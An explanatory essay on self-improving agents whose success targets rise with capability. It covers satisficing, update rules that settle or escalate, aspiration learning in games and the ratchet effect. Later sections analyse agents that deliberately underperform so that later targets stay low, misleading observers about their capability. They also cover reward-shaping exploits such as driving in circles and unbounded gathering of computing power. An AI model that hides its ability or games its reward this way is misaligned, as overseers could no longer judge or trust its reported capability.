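# Self-improving agents whose targets rise with their ability

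## What does it mean for an agent's standards to rise with its capability?

An agent's standards rise with its capability when it requires better performance to count as success as it improves. A runner who has finished a race in fifty minutes starts to aim for forty-eight, and a company bases next year's profit target on this year's profit. Programmers can design software to do the same. Rising standards matter most in self-improving agents, whose actions raise their own later ability by learning, training a successor or changing their own code. Such an agent can raise the ability that its standard follows, so it is not obvious that either ever stops rising.

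Suppose a program plans delivery routes, receives a score between 0 and 100 for each run, and counts a run as a success only if its score beats the average of the last ten. If that average is 62 and the next run scores 65, the run succeeds. The 65 then replaces the oldest score, say 60, and raises the average to 62.5. A score of 62.3 would now fail, though it would have succeeded one run earlier. Real programs work in much this way. Ranked-reward learners, for example, earn a reward only for beating their own recent record.

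*Performance* is what the program does on a given run, here 65. *Capability* is how well it can do at full effort, which a single run can't establish. A program able to score 80 may score 65 because that day's map was awkward. The *target*, which researchers mostly call the *aspiration level*, is the level that counts as success, first 62 and then 62.5. The *update rule* computes the next target from past targets and past performance. This program's rule uses only past performance, so ten poor runs would lower the target even if the program's capability had not changed.

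A target is one kind of *reference point*, the level against which an outcome feels or scores like a gain or a loss. Other reference points influence behaviour less. *The Consumer’s Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level* (van Baal, 2026) distinguishes the price a shopper thinks is normal or fair from the highest price they will pay. The fair price affects how the shopper judges an offer, but the highest acceptable price determines whether they buy, and only that price is an aspiration level.

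### From Lewin's experiments to Simon's satisficing

The idea took shape around 1930 among the students of the psychologist Kurt Lewin. In their experiments, a person attempted a task several times and, before each attempt, either predicted a score or picked the difficulty of the next task. *A Review of Procedural Variations in Level of Aspiration Studies* (Ricciuti, 1951) traced the method to Tamara Dembo and Ferdinand Hoppe and catalogued how later experimenters applied it to motor tasks, arithmetic, college courses and athletics. Some experimenters told people their true scores, some told them nothing, and some reported fictitious scores arranged in advance, which let the experimenter decide who succeeded.

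In papers from 1942 and 1946, collected in *Field Theory In Social Science*, Lewin defined the level of aspiration as "the degree of difficulty of the goal toward which a person is striving". He reported that success tends to raise it and failure to lower it. Group standards also affect it, and a child far above or below the group's average may keep a level that never matches the child's ability. Lewin thought only some goals involve an aspiration. A six-month-old reaching for a rattle is content even if somebody moves the rattle closer. A three-year-old jumping from the third step may refuse help, because jumping unaided has become part of the goal. The route-planning program is more like the infant, since a higher score counts however it was achieved.

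Economists adopted the idea for a different purpose. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon set out to replace "economic man", who surveys every option and picks the one he most prefers. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. In his alternative, a person classes outcomes as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. A chess player using this method stops at the first good move. Simon tried it on two middle-game positions and reduced the lines worth examining to fewer than a hundred, out of about 10²⁴ legal variations over sixteen moves. In 1956 he named the procedure *satisficing*.

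In Simon's account the target also moves. The aspiration level rises when a person finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find. He admitted that this principle was vague, but its purpose was clear. Raising a target that is too low reduces the number of acceptable options, and lowering one that nothing meets makes some options acceptable. So in the model that made moving targets famous, their movement helps the search end. Simon also noted that an organism can widen the set of options it considers instead of lowering its target, and he called an organism more persistent the more it relies on widening.

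Later researchers turned the principle into a formula, the attainment discrepancy model, which van Baal restates. In words it reads:

next target = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × last target + *b*₂ × (last performance − last target)

With *b*₀ = 0, *b*₁ = 1 and *b*₂ = 0.5, a target of 62 and a performance of 70 give a next target of 66, halfway between the two. With *b*₀ = 2, *b*₁ = 1 and *b*₂ = 1, the old target cancels out, so the next target is always two points above the agent's latest performance, in this case 72. A target set a fixed amount or percentage above current performance is called a *stretch target*.

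The formula treats success and failure alike, but Simon already suspected that real adjustment is uneven. van Baal therefore gives the two directions separate weights. The model predicts that shoppers lower their highest acceptable price more readily after seeing a bargain than they raise it after seeing only expensive offers. For a shopper, a lower limit is a stricter standard, so this is *ratcheting*, in which the standard tightens after success and loosens less, or not at all, after failure. In an online experiment with 428 participants, the model as a whole explained well how these limits moved. The limits still moved both ways, and a shopper whose limit loosens at all can eventually find something to buy.

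### Gap, threshold and improvement

Besides the target, we need to know what the agent gains by passing it. Suppose the delivery program scored 60 on its previous run and has a target of 62. Its next score could count in three ways.

| Score on this run | Gap (performance minus target) | Threshold (target met?) | Improvement on the last run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | −1 | no | +1 |
| 63 | +1 | yes | +3 |
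| 90 | +28 | yes | +30 |

Gap scoring subtracts the target from the agent's score, so with a target of 62, a run of 90 is worth 28 and a run of 63 is worth only 1. Within a single run, the target doesn't change which result is best, because subtracting 62 from every score keeps them in the same order. The target can still change how the agent handles risk if shortfalls count more than equal surpluses, as they do for people with loss aversion.

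Threshold scoring makes 63 and 90 equally good when both pass. The obvious objection is that no sensible agent is indifferent between them. In Simon's example, a house owner who will accept $15,000 would surely still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon replied that the offers may come one after another, so the owner never has both at once, and that the extra money may add so little value that a yes-or-no score is a fair approximation. Neither reply helps when the options are available together and more is much better.

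Designers also combine these methods. In *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata* (2018), each artificial agent compares its reward with a running average of its rewards. If the reward reaches that average, the agent strengthens the action it just took in proportion to the reward. If the reward falls short, the agent strengthens the action less as the shortfall grows, down to a fixed minimum.

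Improvement scoring measures only change. A program stuck at 95 scores zero, while one that climbs from 20 to 30 scores ten. Gap scoring becomes the same thing when the target is the last performance. Hill climbing, a standard search method that accepts a change only if it makes things better, is an example. Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, describes it as a search whose aspiration level is any gain above zero. Wall then simulated managers with a more demanding standard, a moving average of their own past gains. Steady progress only just meets this standard, and beating it takes faster progress than before. In the simulations, as the managers' decisions became more interdependent, the targets swung up and down and at times went negative, so that a manager would accept a change for the worse.

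### What can escalate

It is risky to speak of "escalation" without saying what is escalating. For example, the targets of Wall's managers oscillated without growing, but their search became intense enough to threaten the stability of the organisation.

The target is a number, so the scoring scale may cap it. For example, a target that averages scores out of 100 can never exceed 100. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata* also keeps each agent's target between fixed lower and upper bounds.

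Effort, meaning the time, computation and trial and error that an agent spends, has no such ceiling. If each halving of the delivery program's distance to 100 takes twice as much computation as the one before, then raising its target from 99.5 to 99.75 takes twice as much as raising it from 99 to 99.5. Effort can also rise and fall while the target stays fixed. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024), the designer sets one overall target for a learning program. While its returns fall short, the program applies a standard close to that target in every situation and explores widely. Once returns reach the target, the standard in each situation drops to the best result the program already expects there, and exploration dies down.

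An agent may also acquire resources and power as it pursues its targets, including money, hardware, allies and access. Studies of firms suggest how missing a target can lead to this. *Structuring the situation* reviews a theory in which a firm whose performance drops below its aspiration level searches for remedies, first close to the problem and to what it already does, then further out. Tests of the theory have mostly looked at profitability, and the responses examined include research spending, new products, investment in assets and changes of alliance. A firm that misses a profit target can therefore end up owning more than before, but it can also improve a product without growing at all, so a rising target does not by itself imply that an agent will seek ever more resources. In principle, any one of the target, the effort or the resources could grow without limit, which is called *unbounded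 escalation*, while the others do not.

### The comparison with a maximiser

A plain maximiser doesn't need a target to pursue more. A program that maximises its delivery score ranks 81 above 80, and would prefer a higher score at any level, without any score counting as success. If the score has no upper limit and raising it has no downside that the program's objective counts, the pursuit has no natural end. Removing a rising target would therefore not make a maximiser pursue less.

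An agent with a threshold has no reason to do better on a run once it has met its target. The pressure to improve comes instead from the update rule, which raises the target for the next run. A designer could freeze or cap that rule without changing the rest of the agent.

An agent's behaviour alone can make it hard to tell an aspiration level from a threshold set by maximising. In an appendix, Simon works out the best acceptance price for a house seller who knows the odds of future offers. On any day, it equals the price the seller can expect to get by refusing that day and choosing well afterwards. This price may change from day to day, as an aspiration level does, but it comes entirely from maximising. A seller without such knowledge starts with a high price and adjusts it after seeing the offers, so only this seller's standard responds to experience of success and failure.

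### The worry, and a first doubt

A self-improving agent whose targets rise with its ability could escalate endlessly. When it meets its target, the update rule raises the target to the level just reached or beyond it. If the new target is beyond that level, repeating the same performance would fall short. The agent can make up the shortfall by becoming more capable, but then the target rises again. A fixed target of 80 would have let the agent stop at 80, but a rising one gives it no stopping point. Since money and computing power help with almost any target, each round also gives it a new reason to gather more of them. *The self regulation problem as an inexact steepest descent method* (2012) takes up a theory of human behaviour centred on a similar figure, "the endless unsatisfied man", who moves from one near goal to the next and only ever partly satisfies his aspirations. But even he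 gives up on some of his needs and makes only worthwhile changes.

A target that follows ability may stop rising when ability does. The delivery program's target is an average of its own recent scores, so it cannot exceed the best of them. If the program levels off at 80, so does the target. People seem to be limited in a similar way. Lewin reported that they experience success and failure mainly with tasks close to the limit of their ability, and that tasks far too hard for them produce neither feeling. A person at that limit would then have little reason to feel unfinished about tasks well beyond it. But the same papers record an exception. A child among much more able children may constantly feel failure over tasks far out of reach, because the group sets the standard.

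An agent whose performance levels off may still not be satisfied. If a program's target is to beat its own average and it scores exactly 80 every time, it fails on every run, and whether it keeps trying to improve depends on how it responds to failure. A self-improving agent can also work on raising the limit on its performance, so it need not level off until self-improvement stops yielding gains. Even then, a rule that always sets the target two points above current performance would leave a shortfall.

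## When does a rising target grow without limit, and when does it settle?

The answer depends on how the target moves and on how much of the shortfall the agent can make up. Let *p* be the agent's performance and *a* its target, and suppose that in each round the agent closes a fixed fraction *h* of the gap between them:

next *p* = *p* + *h* × (*a* − *p*)

With *p* at 100, *a* at 110 and *h* at 0.5, the agent performs at 105 in the next round. The agent doesn't look ahead, so it never holds back to keep its next target low. The calculations from here to the published models are illustrations and don't describe any real system. Performance starts at 100 and *h* is 0.5 unless the text gives another value.

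### Four update rules

| Update rule | First target | Performance after 50 rounds | Target after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points above current performance | 110 | 350 | 360 |
| 10% above current performance | 110 | about 1,147 | about 1,261 |
| Moves 30% of the way toward performance each round | 120 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| Best result so far (ability stays at 100, results vary by luck) | the first result | 100 on average | about 122 on average |

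The ten-point stretch raises performance by five points each round, or 250 points in fifty rounds. The ten-percent stretch starts with the same target and the same first gain, but it multiplies performance by 1.05 each round. After ten rounds the two agents are at 150 and 163, and after fifty the second agent's performance is more than three times the first's. Neither agent ever meets its target, but performance grows without limit as long as each new target is set at least as far ahead as the last and the agent keeps closing part of the gap.

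In the third row the target gives way too. Call the fraction it moves *b*, here 0.3. In the first round performance rises from 100 to 110 while the target falls from 120 to 114, and in the second they reach 112 and 112.8. The gap shrinks from 20 to 4 to 0.8, because each round leaves only 1 − *h* − *b* of it, or one fifth. Both end at a weighted average of the two starting values:

resting level = (*b* × first performance + *h* × first target) ÷ (*b* + *h*)

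In this example, the resting level is (30 + 60) ÷ 0.8, or 112.5. It depends on the initial target: if that had been 200, the same agent would have settled at 162.5. If the original target could not fall, performance would rise to 120 and stop, so ratcheting leads to unbounded escalation only if something also pushes the target up.

If an agent's target is its best result so far, luck can raise the target even when ability stays constant. This requires results to vary, since otherwise the best result would equal current performance. Suppose ability stays at 100 and results follow a normal distribution around it with a standard deviation of 10. The record then averages about 15 points above ability after ten tries, 25 after a hundred, 32 after a thousand and 49 after a million. It has no ceiling, but it rises more and more slowly. New records also become rare, because the chance that a given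 try sets one is one divided by the number of tries so far. On its thousandth try, the agent has a 99.9% chance of missing its target, even though its ability hasn't declined.

However, a record target can rise without limit if the agent can learn its way toward a lucky result. Suppose its ability closes half the gap to the record after each try. As its ability rises, further lucky results set new records, and the agent gains just under three points a round indefinitely. The record target then works like a stretch target, because lucky results keep it above the agent's ability.

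### What stops the climb

In the attainment discrepancy model, a small change in the parameters can decide whether the target grows without limit or settles. The model adds a fixed amount *b*₀ each round, *b*₁ is the share of the old target that carries over, and *b*₂ is the pull toward actual performance. Suppose the agent above sets its target this way, with *b*₁ exactly 1. If *b*₀ is zero, the result is the averaging rule, which settles. If *b*₀ is positive, the agent ends up gaining *h* × *b*₀ ÷ (*h* + *b*₂) points a round forever. With *b*₀ = 2 and *b*₂ = 0.5, that is one point a round. But if *b*₁ is 0.99, both target and performance settle at *b*₀ ÷ (1 − *b*₁), which is 200. From a start at 100, both versions rise for many rounds, so an observer who saw only the early ones could easily mistake the version that settles for the one that keeps growing.

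Lowering the target after failure may not be enough to stop growth. In the formula, raising *b*₂ from 0.5 to 1 doubles the downward pull of each miss on the target, but growth only slows from one point a round to two thirds of a point. The outcome depends on whether the agent still pushes its target upward after a miss. Suppose an agent sets a ten-point stretch only after a success and otherwise moves its target 30% of the way toward its performance. Starting from a target of 110, it levels off at 106.25. But if it counts a result within one point of the target as a success, it succeeds after two rounds, sets a new stretch and climbs by an average of three points a round.

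If a task has a best possible score, performance stops improving once the agent reaches it. On a scale that ends at 150, an agent using the ten-point stretch reaches the top in ten rounds. Its target may then stay at 160, permanently out of reach, unless the designer caps the target or the agent lowers it after failing.

Whether shrinking returns limit growth depends on what they shrink with. Suppose *h* falls in inverse proportion to performance, from 0.5 at 100 to 0.25 at 200. The ten-percent stretch then adds exactly five points a round, because the agent closes a smaller fraction of a proportionally wider gap. The ten-point stretch slows down but still reaches about 246 after fifty rounds. Neither has a ceiling, because the target always stays above performance and the agent always closes part of the gap. Growth ends only if *h* reaches zero at some finite level.

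Returns may instead shrink with each round, as when an agent uses up its ideas. If *h* halves every round, the ten-point stretch yields gains of 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, which never add up to more than 10. If the gains are 5, 5/2, 5/3, 5/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit, though a million rounds bring performance only to about 172. For both kinds of stretch, performance has a limit exactly when the values of *h* over all future rounds have a finite sum.

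If each further point takes more computing than the last, an agent that weighs this against the gain eventually stops improving. Suppose one more point takes 1 unit of computing at a performance of 100, and the computing needed doubles with every 50 points. An agent willing to spend at most 8 units on a point stops at 250, still ten points short of its target. By then, each round's five-point gain takes about 40 units, up from about 5 at the start. An agent that spends a fixed 5 units per round never stops improving, but it slows down and reaches only about 208 after fifty rounds.

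All of this assumes that the agent closes the same fraction *h* of a wide gap as of a narrow one, and people may not. Ray and Genicot's *Aspirations and Inequality* develops a theory in which aspirations moderately above a person's standard of living encourage investment, while still higher ones can lead to frustration and lower investment. In the terms used here, *h* falls as the gap widens. A more ambitious rule can therefore produce less growth in an agent that gets discouraged. For example, a 10% stretch with *h* at 0.5 gives 5% growth a round, but a 50% stretch that cuts *h* to 0.05 gives only 2.5%.

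### What keeps it going

A stretch rule can keep raising the target only until the measure reaches its maximum. Test scores and win rates have a maximum, but revenue, users reached and problems solved have none that an agent is likely to reach soon. A designer who switches an agent's target from a score out of 100 to a running total removes that limit, perhaps without meaning to.

The agent must also keep *h* from dwindling. A self-improving agent can do this by using some of its gains to get better at improving. If the work becomes twice as hard and the agent becomes twice as good at it, *h* stays the same. If ability grows faster than difficulty, *h* rises.

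But the target then limits how fast the agent can grow. An agent that aims for its target and doesn't overshoot it can close at most the whole gap, so *h* can't exceed 1. With *h* at 1, the agent reaches 600 after fifty rounds with the ten-point stretch and about 11,739 with the ten-percent stretch, which is far more than 1,147. But even with the ten-percent stretch, it can't grow by more than 10% in a round, however capable it becomes, whereas a maximiser has no such limit.

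This limit applies to growth per round, but growth per hour can still accelerate if the rounds get shorter. Suppose *h* is back at 0.5 in the ten-percent stretch, and the time a round takes is inversely proportional to performance. Each round then lasts 1/1.05 as long as the one before, so infinitely many rounds fit into 21 times the length of the first. No physical machine could keep this up, and real AI systems may get much smaller returns from working on themselves. But we can infer little about growth per month from a modest stretch per round unless we also know how long the rounds last.

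### Adaptive targets in models of search

Researchers who build moving targets into their models nearly always use some form of averaging. Wall, for example, simulated organisations of four managers, each in charge of three yes-or-no decisions, over 250 periods, with 2,500 runs per scenario. Each manager's target was a moving average of past gains that gave equal weight to the latest gain and the previous target. If gains had stayed at five points a period, the target would have settled at five, and managers who only met it would have kept improving forever.

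That didn't happen, because the problem had a best solution. When the managers' decisions didn't affect one another, targets jumped in the first periods, when improvements were easy, and then dropped to about zero. The organisations finished at 99.3% of the best possible performance on average, and 60% of runs found the best solution. The managers remained willing to search widely, though. Wall let them consider more alternatives whenever they had trouble finding a satisfactory one, and managers who had already reached the best solution always had trouble. They couldn't tell that they had reached it, so the number of alternatives they were willing to examine rose to nearly six of the seven available and stayed there.

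When the managers' decisions depended moderately on one another, performance fell to 85.5% of the maximum and the organisations changed course in about 60% of periods. Wall attributes the damage to wide search, which makes managers react more often to one another's last move. Wall's comparisons also suggest that wide search, rather than the moving target, was responsible. Managers with a fixed target of any gain above zero reached 89.0% if they examined two alternatives per period, but only 75.2% if they examined six.

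The economist Reinhard Selten's aspiration adaptation theory, which Wall counts among the descendants of satisficing, does not measure all goals on a single scale. A firm may care about profit, market share and cash in hand without having any rate at which it would trade one for another. Each goal has its own series of target levels. If the present combination of targets looks out of reach, the firm lowers one target by a step. If a higher combination looks feasible, it raises one target by a step, starting with the most urgent goal. The firm stops adjusting its targets when it thinks it can reach the present combination and no single step up looks feasible.

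This procedure settles when the set of feasible combinations stays fixed, but nothing in it stops targets from rising if that set keeps growing. In a laboratory test, subjects mostly changed their aspirations as the theory predicts, and many kept nearly the same aspiration levels for several periods. These subjects tended to be more successful. Some of them then departed from the theory to look for a more profitable level at which to settle, so targets can change even after they have settled.

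### Adaptive targets in games

Game theorists have proved more, but for a narrower setting. *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998) models two players who repeatedly play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player repeats an action if its payoff at least met the target, and may switch if the payoff fell short, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Targets follow the payoffs, and occasional random jolts also move them. According to Ray's annotated list of papers, *Aspirations and Behavioral*, the proof shows that with slow enough updating and rare enough jolts, both players must ultimately cooperate most of the time.

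Napel (2002), in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, applied the same rule to bargaining. One player offers either an even split, worth 2 to each, or a lopsided one, worth 3 to the proposer and 1 to the other player, who can refuse the lopsided split and leave both with nothing. Each player's next target is a weighted average of their old target and latest payoff. Napel proves that, without jolts, play settles with probability one into a state where each player's target equals their payoff. One such state is permanent disagreement, in which both players' payoffs and targets are zero.

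A single jolt can disrupt that state by raising a player's target above zero, and the switch that follows may well land on a split that satisfies both players. Returning to disagreement is much harder. When targets move slowly, they take an enormous number of rounds to fall to zero, and one of the dissatisfied players will probably switch before then. Napel proves that disagreement therefore disappears from long-run play as jolts become rare and updating becomes slow. Even in a simulation with one jolt in every twenty updates, where targets moved a fifth of the way toward each payoff, the players spent only about 1.5% of the time in disagreement.

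In Napel's simulations, when the two players together want more than the surplus allows, the one who gives way first tends to end up with the worse split, so stubborn players earn more on average. An agent that competes with others over a fixed amount can thus gain from a high target that it is slow to lower. But if both players are stubborn, they disagree more often and their joint earnings fall.

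How fast the target moves also matters. Masuda and Nakamura (2018), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, simulated learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma and found that they cooperate if they respond strongly to success and failure and their targets don't adjust to payoffs too quickly. But if the target closes less than about 3% of the gap between it and the payoff each round, it can't reach its resting level within 1,000 rounds, and cooperation depends on where the target started.

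A target may settle at a poor level, depending on where it starts. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (Tanabe and Masuda, 2018) simulates pairs of agents in a game where mutual cooperation gave each player 4 and mutual defection gave each 2. Pairs that began by defecting with targets below 2 found that payoff satisfactory and went on defecting, and their targets converged to 2. Pairs that began with higher targets ended at 4. The abilities, the game and the update rule were the same in both cases. A single accidental move could get the first kind of pair out of mutual defection if their targets moved less than about 18% of the way toward each payoff. *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001) proves that a range of efficient outcomes can be resting points, each reached from its own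 set of initial targets.

Some game models base the target on something other than a player's own average payoff. Masuda and Nakamura mention one whose target follows the player's best payoff so far, as the record rule does. *Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games* models players whose interests coincide. If their initial aspiration is high enough and they are subject to suitable random trembles, they almost certainly converge on the outcome that is best for everyone. Vega Redondo and Palomino (1996), in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave a whole population a shared aspiration. This aspiration converges under quite general conditions, and if players respond strongly enough to dissatisfaction, a steady share of them, always less than half, keeps cooperating.

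The games in these theorems have a fixed table of payoffs, so players can choose better but can't make the best outcome any better. Napel also lets no target exceed the largest payoff its holder could receive. Targets in these games could never grow without limit, because the games include neither a stretch nor an agent that enlarges its own opportunities. The theorems show where a target settles, how much luck it takes to get there and whether that outcome is good, but they aren't evidence that rising standards settle in general.

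The same holds for the most recent of these models, from Chasparis's *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025). It allows any number of players and actions, requires positive payoffs and tolerates small errors in measuring them. Each target is again a bounded running average, and it moves more slowly than the player's choice of actions. Chasparis proves that, without deliberate random trials, players end up repeating one combination of actions forever, whatever the starting point, with targets close to the payoffs from that combination. If they make such trials only rarely, play still spends nearly all its time in states of this kind. Settling doesn't require a slow target. In the earlier 2018 model, from *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata*, the target moves faster than the choice of actions, and only the equilibria with the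 best payoffs persist in coordination games.

The proof that the player settles relies more on repetition strengthening an action than on payoffs meeting the target. Even a disappointing payoff slightly strengthens the action that led to it, so from any state the player has some chance of repeating the same action forever, and eventually does. The same reasoning seems to apply even if the target is stuck at its upper bound, above every payoff in the game. Such a player would miss its target in every round and explore for longer, but would still settle on one action.

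## What does an agent do if it knows that success will raise its target?

The agents in the calculations so far did not look ahead. An agent that knows the rule for updating its target can foresee that success now will make later rounds harder, and it may hold back to keep its future targets low. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Whether an agent has any reason to hold back depends mainly on how it scores success.

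Suppose an agent performs at 100, could reach 110 at any time and has five rounds left. Effort doesn't reduce its reward, and a reward is worth the same in any round. The agent can improve by all ten points in the first round and stay at 110, or improve by two points each round. Its target or record starts at 100, and it can't change the scoring or the update rule.

| Reward in each round | Total for taking all ten points at once | Total for improving two points a round |
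|---|---|---|
| Gain over the last round | 10 | 10 |
| Performance minus a target that moves 20% of the way toward performance | 33.6 | 23.1 |
| 1 for beating the record, otherwise 0 | 1 | 5 |

An agent has reason to improve at once if it is judged against the moving target, to delay if it is judged against the record, and to do neither in particular if it is judged on its gain over the last round. As before, the calculations are illustrations unless the text names a source.

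### Rewards for improving on the last round

If an agent goes from 100 to 104, slips to 103 and then reaches 110, improvement scoring gives it 4, −1 and 7, which add up to 10. Any other route from 100 to 110 gives the same total, because each level in between counts once as an achievement and once as the base for the next round:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) + (*p*₂ − *p*₁) + … + (*p*ₙ − *p*ₙ₋₁) = *p*ₙ − *p*₀

This is a telescoping sum, which depends only on the agent's starting and final levels. The agent can't change its starting level, so its only incentive is to reach a high final level. It gains nothing by improving early and could stay at the same level for forty-nine rounds, then improve in the fiftieth.

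Discounting gives the agent a reason to improve sooner. Suppose a reward is worth only a fraction *g*, say 0.9, of the same reward one round earlier. In an endless run, an extra point of performance in one round adds 1 to that round's reward and takes 1 from the next round's, because it raises the base. The later loss is worth only 0.9, so the point has a net value of 1 − *g*, or 0.1. A plain maximiser, which adds up discounted performance, gets the full value of each point. Because the agent gets the same fraction of that value in every round, the two rank all plans in the same order.

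Designers of learning programs rely on the same cancellation. In reward shaping, they give a program extra rewards for progress because the real reward comes too rarely to learn from, for example only when the program reaches a goal. The program may then learn to collect the extras instead of doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the extras leave the best way of acting unchanged if they take this form:

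extra reward = *g* × potential of the new state − potential of the old state

The potential is a number that the designer assigns to each state, such as its closeness to the goal. Over an endless run, the discounted extra rewards cancel except for the starting potential, which the program can't affect. *Reward Shaping* traces the result to work by Porteus in 1975 and mentions a later extension to potentials that change over time. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a program with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with different estimates of its actions' values.

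If the potential is the agent's own performance, a bonus in exactly this form does not change how ambitious the agent is. The plain gain over the last round exceeds that bonus by (1 − *g*) × current performance, and this difference gives the agent its incentive to perform well.

The cancellation fails if losses don't count. The slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe an agent that earned rewards only for progress toward its destination and learned to drive in circles. Similarly, an agent that scores its improvements but ignores its relapses could alternate between 60 and 80, earning 20 every other round without any lasting improvement.

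### Rewards for beating a target that follows performance

Now let the reward be performance minus the target, *p* − *a*, and let the target move a fraction *b* of the way toward performance each round:

next *a* = *a* + *b* × (*p* − *a*)

It follows that *p* − *a* = (next *a* − *a*) ÷ *b*. Each reward is the target's rise divided by *b*, so the total reward over a run is the target's total rise divided by *b*. With *b* at 0.2, the agent averages a reward of 5 a round only if its target rises by an average of 1 point a round. If performance can't exceed 150 and the target starts at 100, the agent can't earn more than 250 in total, however long it runs.

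To see whether the agent should hold back, follow one extra point of performance. It earns 1 straight away and raises the next target by 0.2. That costs the agent 0.2 in the next round, 0.16 in the one after, then 0.128 and so on, as the target forgets the success. Without discounting, these costs eventually add up to 1 and cancel the gain. With *g* at 0.9 they add up to only 0.64, so the agent keeps 36% of the point's value. In general:

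share kept = 1 − (*g* × *b*) ÷ (1 − *g* × (1 − *b*)) = (1 − *g*) ÷ (1 − *g* × (1 − *b*))

Because the share is the same in every round, the agent's total reward is this share of its discounted performance, minus a constant that depends only on the first target. Multiplying every plan's value by 0.36 and subtracting the same number from each can't change their order, even when the plans involve risk, so the agent ranks plans exactly as a plain maximiser does. If the maximiser would gather computing power without limit, so would this agent.

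This equivalence holds only if the run is endless, *b* is constant, the target falls as readily as it rises, and surpluses count as much as equal shortfalls. The agent must also give no weight to the effort it spends. Over ten rounds without discounting, for instance, a point in the last round counts fully because it cannot raise any later target, while a point in the first round counts for only 0.13. The agent still does its best in every round if the rounds are independent, but if it has a fixed amount of effort to divide among them, it saves that effort for the end.

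An agent may avoid a brief success if shortfalls count more than surpluses or if its target can never fall, but it still gains from lasting improvement. Suppose an agent normally performs at its target of 100 and could manage a single round at 110. With *g* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.2, the burst is worth 3.6 under the symmetric rule. If shortfalls count 2.25 times as much as surpluses, the burst is worth −4.5, since the agent spends the following rounds below a raised target. If the target can rise but never fall, the burst is worth −8 even without loss aversion. A permanent move to 110 is worth about 36 in all three cases.

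Counting effort against the agent's gains changes the result much more. Suppose performance *p* requires *p*² ÷ 200 in effort each round. A plain maximiser chooses 100, where the effort for one more point equals the gain from it. The agent with the moving target keeps only 36% of each point but still bears all the effort, so it chooses 36. A more patient agent does even less: with *g* at 0.99, it keeps about 5% of each point and performs at about 5.

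### Rewards for beating a record

Under record scoring, the agent has a reason to hold back even if effort carries no penalty. An agent that can improve by ten points in total earns 5 if it spreads the improvement over five rounds, and 1 if it makes it all at once. Discounting by 0.9 a round lowers the 5 only to 4.1. Because beating the record by more earns nothing extra, the agent improves as little as it can each time. If it had fifty rounds and could improve by a fifth of a point at a time, it would spread the same ten points over all fifty.

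The agent's performance is then a poor measure of its capability. Someone who watched only its scores would see slow, steady progress and could mistake it for learning. Unlike a maximiser, the agent also has only a limited use for capability. If each new record must be at least one point higher than the last, the agent can use at most fifty points of room for improvement over fifty rounds, and any capability beyond that does not help it.

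### Planners and factories

The ratchet effect got its name from Soviet industry, where officials rather than the factories set the targets. According to *Enterprise, Soviet*, planners preferred output targets that were high for a factory's capacity, based them on how well it had fulfilled earlier plans, and paid managers large bonuses for meeting them. Cliff's *Russia* gives an example from a 1955 Soviet newspaper. The Kornevskii brick plant had cut its baking cycle to 9.8 hours, against an industry average of 12.4, and its plan for the next year required 9.7. When the plant ran short of raw materials, it missed its plan and was counted among the lagging enterprises, even though it was still producing more per unit of equipment than other plants that had met their plans.

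The economist Evsei Liberman (1962) proposed a remedy in *Improve Economic Management and Planning*. Enterprises would have fewer binding targets, and their bonuses would depend on profits, measured against a stable norm for each branch of industry. A factory that did well would then not raise its own standard.

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, turned the factory's problem into mathematics. The enterprise knows how its current performance will affect later targets, and it weighs a higher reward now against more demanding targets in the future. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, give a simple version for salespeople who earn a commission on sales above a goal and for whom selling gets harder the more they sell. If one extra sale raises the next goal by *k*, the best level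 of sales is:

sales = commission × (1 − *g* × *k*) − a personal cost of selling

With *g* at 0.9 and *k* at 0.5, a salesperson should work as if the commission were 55% of its stated rate.

Weitzman's enterprise faces a rule that the planner has promised to follow. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, objected that planners seldom bind themselves to such rules, and modelled a game over two periods. Only the firm knows whether its productivity is high or low. The planner offers a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of output, sees what the firm produces and then sets new terms. If the firm has revealed high productivity, the planner leaves it no surplus in the second period. If a highly productive firm has made its productivity look low, the planner offers terms generous enough to keep a less productive firm running, and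 the highly productive firm profits from them.

Suppose that costs rise with the square of output, as in an example from Freixas and colleagues. At a bonus of 10 per unit, the more productive firm would normally make 20 units and the other firm 10. If the productive firm makes only 10, it loses 25 in profit. But if this convinces the planner that it is the less productive kind, and the bonus stays at 10, it earns a surplus of 50 in the second period instead of nothing. Hiding its ability is therefore profitable if the firm values the second period at more than half the first. If it values the second period at 90% of the first, the planner must raise the first bonus to about 13.4 to make honesty as profitable as hiding.

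In the general model, a productive firm may reveal that it is productive, hide this, or choose between the two at random, depending on the bonus and on how much it values the future. When a higher bonus makes hiding more costly, the planner's best first-period bonus is at least as high as it would be if there were only one period. Sometimes the planner's best option is to offer terms under which the less productive firm can't operate, so a productive firm could hide only by producing nothing.

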